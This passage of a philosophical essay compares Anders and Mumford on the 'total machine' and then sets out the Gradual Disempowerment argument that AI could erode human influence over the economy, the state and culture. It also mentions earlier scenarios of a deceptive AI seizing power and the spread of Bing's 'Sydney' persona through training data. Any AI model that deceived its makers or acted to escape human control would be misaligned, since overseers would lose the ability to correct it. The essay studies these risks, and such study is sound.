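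Mumford is less consistent about who commands the modern machine. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) wrote that authority had passed from an all-powerful king to the system itself, which had trapped even its managers and scientists. As Loeb points out in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, he also imagined a successor to the king in the 1970 book, a "Central Computer" that would see everything and make the final decisions. A president, a system without a head and a computer call for very different kinds of resistance; voters can remove a president, for example.

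The ancient machine ran largely on punishment, and Mumford thinks the modern one runs mostly on rewards. In 1964 he called the arrangement a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may have food, housing, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even the rich of earlier ages hardly knew. In return, they must ask only for what the system provides and accept all of it, in the amounts the system requires. Mumford did not belittle these goods, but he thought that once people had accepted the offer, they would have no other choices left.

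### Where they differ

Anders does not mention Mumford in either part of "The Obsolescence of Machines". The English version of his 1979 footnote contains the word "megamachine", but that version seems to have been translated from a Spanish one, so the word may be a translator's and doesn't prove that Anders borrowed the idea from Mumford. Anders had written down the idea of a total machine by 1960 and published it in the first letter to Klaus Eichmann in 1964, before either volume of Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine* appeared.

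Anders and Mumford disagree most clearly about what drives the process. Anders thinks it comes from machines' need for reliable surroundings and leads to political domination. For Mumford, domination comes first, and rulers adopt whatever techniques serve it. Mumford's account can explain why a state builds a bomb or chooses a group of people to kill, which Anders's technological totalitarianism could not. But the power grid of 1965 fits Anders's account better. The Federal Power Commission had no specific responsibility for the network's reliability and could only encourage companies to connect. No central ruler made them do so; they connected because large shared plants were cheaper and neighbours could help in an emergency.

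Mumford and Anders also place people differently. In Mumford's account, people were the machine's first parts, and engineers have been replacing them with metal and circuits ever since, partly because people can disobey. Anders starts with devices and adds people as operators, raw material and customers. He gives customers an especially humiliating role. In 1979 he wrote that people should now pray for daily hunger instead of daily bread, since they have to keep consuming for production to continue, and the advertising industry exists to make them want to. Mumford's customers at least get something they value from the bargain they make.

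Mumford's way out of the bargain was resistance, refusal and withdrawal, as CounterPunch sums it up. He could hope for this because he thought the machine's power rested on belief. According to Mumford, the ancient megamachine's one lasting product was the myth that it was "absolutely irresistible" and, for those who did not oppose it, ultimately good. By that standard, Anders was repeating the myth when he wrote that the union of the machines could no longer fail. Mumford called his own forecast a warning about what might happen.

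Anders had less hope. In his 1979 preface he called the technological age "definitive and irrevocable", but he also explained that the second volume came so late because he had spent years campaigning against nuclear weapons and the Vietnam War. He had thought resisting that war was a duty, though it had little chance of success. When North Vietnam won, he admitted that this contradicted his conviction that technocracy had already triumphed. He then played down the victory, arguing that it had left American supremacy intact and the victors exhausted.

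Mumford's remedy has a weakness that Anders had noticed in 1956, when he told a heckler that people can't do without the appliances their lives depend on. Ceasing to believe in the New York subway would not have freed a passenger stuck in it during the blackout. Loeb similarly argues that once most people have accepted the bribe of smartphones and social media, something more like blackmail keeps the others using them, because quitting would cut them off from what goes on around them.

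Some of Mumford's 1964 proposals avoid this problem because they do not ask individuals to leave the system on their own. He wanted to cut the whole system back until it allowed human alternatives, for example by redesigning cities for people on foot. Such a city would also have the emergency reserve that Anders asked for after the blackout. When the power failed on 9 November 1965, New Yorkers who lived within walking distance of their work could still get home.

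## Later arguments about losing control to a whole system, 1977 to 2026

In 1969 Anders attributed a "will to power" to machines and called this a metaphor, but he did not say what literally drives their expansion. Three later writers described how people can lose control of a technical system that has no will.

### Ellul, Winner and Perrow

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) came closest to Anders. In *Le système technicien* ("The Technological System", 1977), he treated modern techniques as one self-adjusting system. Comunale (2025), in *Tecnica, megamacchina e natura ibrida dell'uomo*, points out that this system is flexible and has many centres, unlike the rigid hierarchy of older industry. It grows because each innovation leads to others. Ellul also saw no reason to believe that technicians were becoming a ruling class. Unlike Anders's total machine, his system can therefore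 surround people on every side without being "monocratic".

The American political theorist Langdon Winner published *Autonomous Technology* in the same year. He used the term "reverse adaptation" to describe how people alter their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, a space agency that has built a Moon rocket looks for another mission that needs one. Everyone involved may be acting sensibly, but nobody asks any more whether the mission is worthwhile. Winner thought that large organisations also influence the bodies that regulate them, promote the needs they serve, and find or invent crises that justify their growth.

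Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) sets out a theory of accidents that fits the 1965 blackout well. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways the operators do not expect, and "tightly coupled" if one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff usually have time to correct a mistake. A nuclear power plant is complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water.

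Perrow thought that such plants need two incompatible kinds of management. People on the spot must be free to improvise when something fails unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires them to follow strict rules set by the centre. The emergency reserves Anders asked for would loosen the coupling but would not make failures easier to foresee.

### Does Anders treat technology as an agent?

Comunale objects that Anders and Ellul tend to treat technology as a subject with its own will and aims. In Anders especially, the great machine becomes almost apocalyptic, and history and political conflict recede. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, asks what became of competition and the accumulation of capital in the 1956 volume. Anders wrote there that it would be "outright absurd" to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey suspects him of a "fetishism of technology",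 which means crediting machines with powers that come from relations between people.

Two other readers defend him. Fuchs thinks that for Anders society and technology shape each other, and that the "world machine" in the first letter to Klaus Eichmann is global capitalism. He concedes that Anders does not say so explicitly. Elke Schwarz, a professor of political theory at Queen Mary University of London, wrote the essay in Political Theology that rejects the label of determinist, for the Political Theology Network's symposium *Günther Anders Today*.

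Both sides can quote Anders. His critics can point to his 1979 preface, where he states plainly that technology "has actually become the subject of history" and that people are merely "co-historical" beside it. But in a footnote to the introduction, he blames the producers' desire for profit. He writes that the lobby for American heavy industry used false statistics about Soviet arms production to create a need for security, and then sold the weapons to meet it. In this account, which is very close to Winner's invented crisis, people are to blame. In his chapter on labour, Anders also says that under capitalism firms must cut jobs to increase profits.

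So Anders did take capital into account, but these passages don't support Fuchs's equation. Anders says that managers pursue rationalisation "not just in the capitalist world". When socialist states boasted of having no unemployment, he replied that they were boasting of their technological backwardness. He evidently expected the same machines to have the same effect whoever owned them.

He also defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, against people who used their name as an insult. He saw signs of collective fear among printers in the 1970s and expected it to grow into a panic, but he thought future machine-breakers would have as little success as the first ones.

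On determinism, Schwarz is right about the tone of the books. The second volume opens with an appeal to interpret change so that the world will not "go on changing without us". That appeal would be pointless if nobody could do anything. However, Anders also says he considers rationalisation unstoppable. He seems to have held people responsible while also having a determinist theory of machines.

Anders hints at a better theory in one remark in the 1979 introduction. He writes that no manager, not even a fanatical rationaliser, can be accused of wanting to make workers unemployed. Managers only want to keep their enterprises from standing idle, yet the result is a world with too many workers, which none of them intended. Anders did not develop this into an account of how a whole society can move in a direction nobody has chosen.

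### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could cause people to lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, even if every AI system did the task somebody had set it. Most earlier warnings about AI taking control described a sudden seizure of power, perhaps by a system that had deceived its makers.

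Their argument starts with two reasons why these institutions have served people at all, however imperfectly. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which Kulveit and colleagues consider more important, is that the institutions depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

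Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the American economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, displaced workers may have no other tasks to take up. Wages would then no longer be the main way ordinary people's wishes direct production.

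This need not look like poverty at first. If output grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 6 percent, workers as a group earn exactly what they did before. The paper calls this smaller share of a larger economy "relative disempowerment". In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though entertainment may be almost free.

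States have needed their inhabitants as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and often to grant them rights. Relying on people also meant that a police officer could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lives on oil revenue can more easily ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would need its citizens even less.

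The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced, passed on and consumed much of the culture. The paper's example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about it became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The authors think Sydney itself did little harm.

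Competition drives this even if no machine wants it. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that does not. A government that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind a rival that automates. The expectation of automation also encourages it, because fewer people train for a profession they expect a machine to take over, and employers then have more reason to buy the machine.

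Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a healthy state would correct a failing economy, or that public opinion would correct the state. First, influence between institutions can also work against the public, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Second, a remedy can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but its citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They need good government more than before, while the government has less reason to provide it.

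### Would people let it happen?

The paper argues that people may not be able to stop this even if they notice it, because companies that gain from automation will use their money to influence the laws and opinions that might restrain them, and each success will give them more money to spend on influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this too simple, because such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding into disaster without serious opposition. Workers have resisted new technology before. Farm labourers in England broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. People also act on what they expect, as when a rumour about a bank leads depositors to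 withdraw their money and the bank fails. Conflict over AI could therefore break out well before the machines can do what people fear.

Jedlička also doubts that the loss of influence would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues claim, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in their 2025 paper, arguing that countries that limit AI to protect their citizens' influence may fall behind economically, which would leave the strongest economies where people have the least say. That danger is real, but the outcome is not certain, since countries can also agree on limits.

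The criticism about feedback is only partly right. Kulveit and colleagues begin with strikes, boycotts, elections and the threat of revolution, and their argument is about what happens to these checks once institutions no longer depend on people. They also propose remedies, including taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions.

The order of events remains in dispute. An automated police force might suppress any uprising, but until a state has one, it still relies on officers who can refuse orders. Likewise, workers can stop production only while production needs them. Jedlička's examples show that people resist while they still have this power, but not that resistance succeeds, since the Luddites and the farm labourers mostly lost. The gradual disempowerment argument therefore seems to give strong reasons to think that waiting is dangerous, but weaker reasons to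 expect that people will wait.

Related work differs on how such a process would end. Jedlička describes a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms slowly weaken society until some event makes it collapse. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without a collapse, since the economy could keep growing. Jedlička also discusses a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves without limit. The model assumes "no external disruptions" other than scarce resources, which excludes the conflicts that Jedlička wants to study.

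*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart for risk managers. It classifies the risk as unintentional and involving many agents, none of which causes a single decisive event. The path runs from more capable AI to its widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people being unable to pay for what they need to survive. Much of the protection would have to come late in this path, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The chart is useful, but because it ends in destitution, it can miss the case in which people live comfortably but have no say.

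### From machine parts to people nobody needs

Competition supplies part of the explanation that Anders's critics found missing. It can push a whole economy in a direction that no machine or person wants, and it brings capital back into the explanation. It also improves on his rule that "what can be made must be made". In a 2024 article quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and co-authors write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This version is consistent with Germany not using its nerve gas, since a weapon that invites retaliation is not effective.

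Anders argued in 1960 that a machine runs best in surroundings that run like a machine, and competition gives companies a motive to create such surroundings. In a 2023 scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. A bottling plant, for example, would order from a glassworks whose software replies within a second, and a glassworks where a clerk replies on Monday would go out of business. Eventually the automated companies supply one another in a closed loop, a "production web", and have no commercial reason to protect people.

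But these companies keep competing instead of merging, and the process depends on that competition. If one apparatus absorbed all the others, as Anders predicted, the competitive pressure would end. The later argument therefore supports his fear that people could lose control of the whole, but not his claim that the whole must become a single machine, because a network of rivals with no one in charge would be enough for people to lose control.

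In most of Anders's writing on the total machine, the apparatus absorbs people as operators, raw material and customers. For Kulveit and colleagues, the trouble starts when the system no longer needs people. By their reasoning, the people in Anders's machine were in a fairly strong position, because the machine needed them and they could therefore stop it. But being needed has never protected everyone. The Nazi state needed workers and soldiers, and it murdered people who could have been both.

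Anders did foresee that people might become superfluous. One section of his 1979 introduction is titled "The world is overmanned", and he mentions a report that the Japanese company Kawasaki already had a factory without workers. He proposed a "workers quotient", the number of people who must work to provide for a hundred. A quotient of 4 means that four people support the other 96, and he expected the figure in industrial countries to fall towards zero. He asked whether humanity would become a "global lumpenproletariat", a mass of people with no place in production. The volume's epigraph contains a warning about "a world without us".

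Mostly, though, Anders worried about what people without work would do all day, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with what people could still demand. He thought that people need to work and that television, sport and hobbies could not replace work. He had once asked a worker who watched a green light in an automated factory how he spent his evenings, and the man said he played football and lifted weights. Anders also feared the political consequences. Mass unemployment had helped the Nazis to power, and he thought it possible that someone would take the gas chambers as a model for dealing with people whom the economy did not need.

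Anders came nearest to the later argument in a story about Molussia, an imaginary country that he used for fables. Its unemployed workers hold "negative strikes", occupying automated factories to demand work. An ordinary strike would be useless, since they have no work to withhold. The executives have them killed, apparently with weapons that leave the buildings intact, and the chronicles suggest that the deaths were not unwelcome. But the occupations continue, and Molussian society eventually collapses. The story is only a paragraph long, but it contains the main point of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people whose work nobody needs have lost their leverage. Its ending differs, because these people can still bring the system down.

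The 2025 paper takes the point further than Anders did. His machines still need customers, which is why he wrote of a prayer for daily hunger. Kulveit and colleagues think even this need could fade if most production went into data centres and other things that AI systems use.

The resemblances are not evidence of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not cite Anders, Mumford, Ellul, Winner or Perrow. It draws instead on economics, political science, research on cultural evolution and earlier work on AI risk.

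Other writers apply Anders to AI directly. In his 2017 article, Fuchs links political bots to Anders's remark that products turn into "pseudo-persons", and cites an estimate that bots sent 36.1 percent of the pro-Trump tweets around the third presidential debate of 2016. But people set up those bots for a purpose, so they are better evidence of how people can use machines than of the effects machines themselves have on us.

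In her essay for Political Theology, Schwarz suggests that the AI industry may be realising Anders's world-as-machine. The industry takes in energy, water and personal data on a huge scale, its users become "co-machinistic" by adopting its standards of speed and efficiency, and staying outside it gets harder. This fits Anders's idea of the world as raw material well, and the difficulty of staying outside also recalls his reply to the heckler in 1956. It fits his idea of a single machine less well, because the companies that build these systems compete for the same electricity, data and customers.
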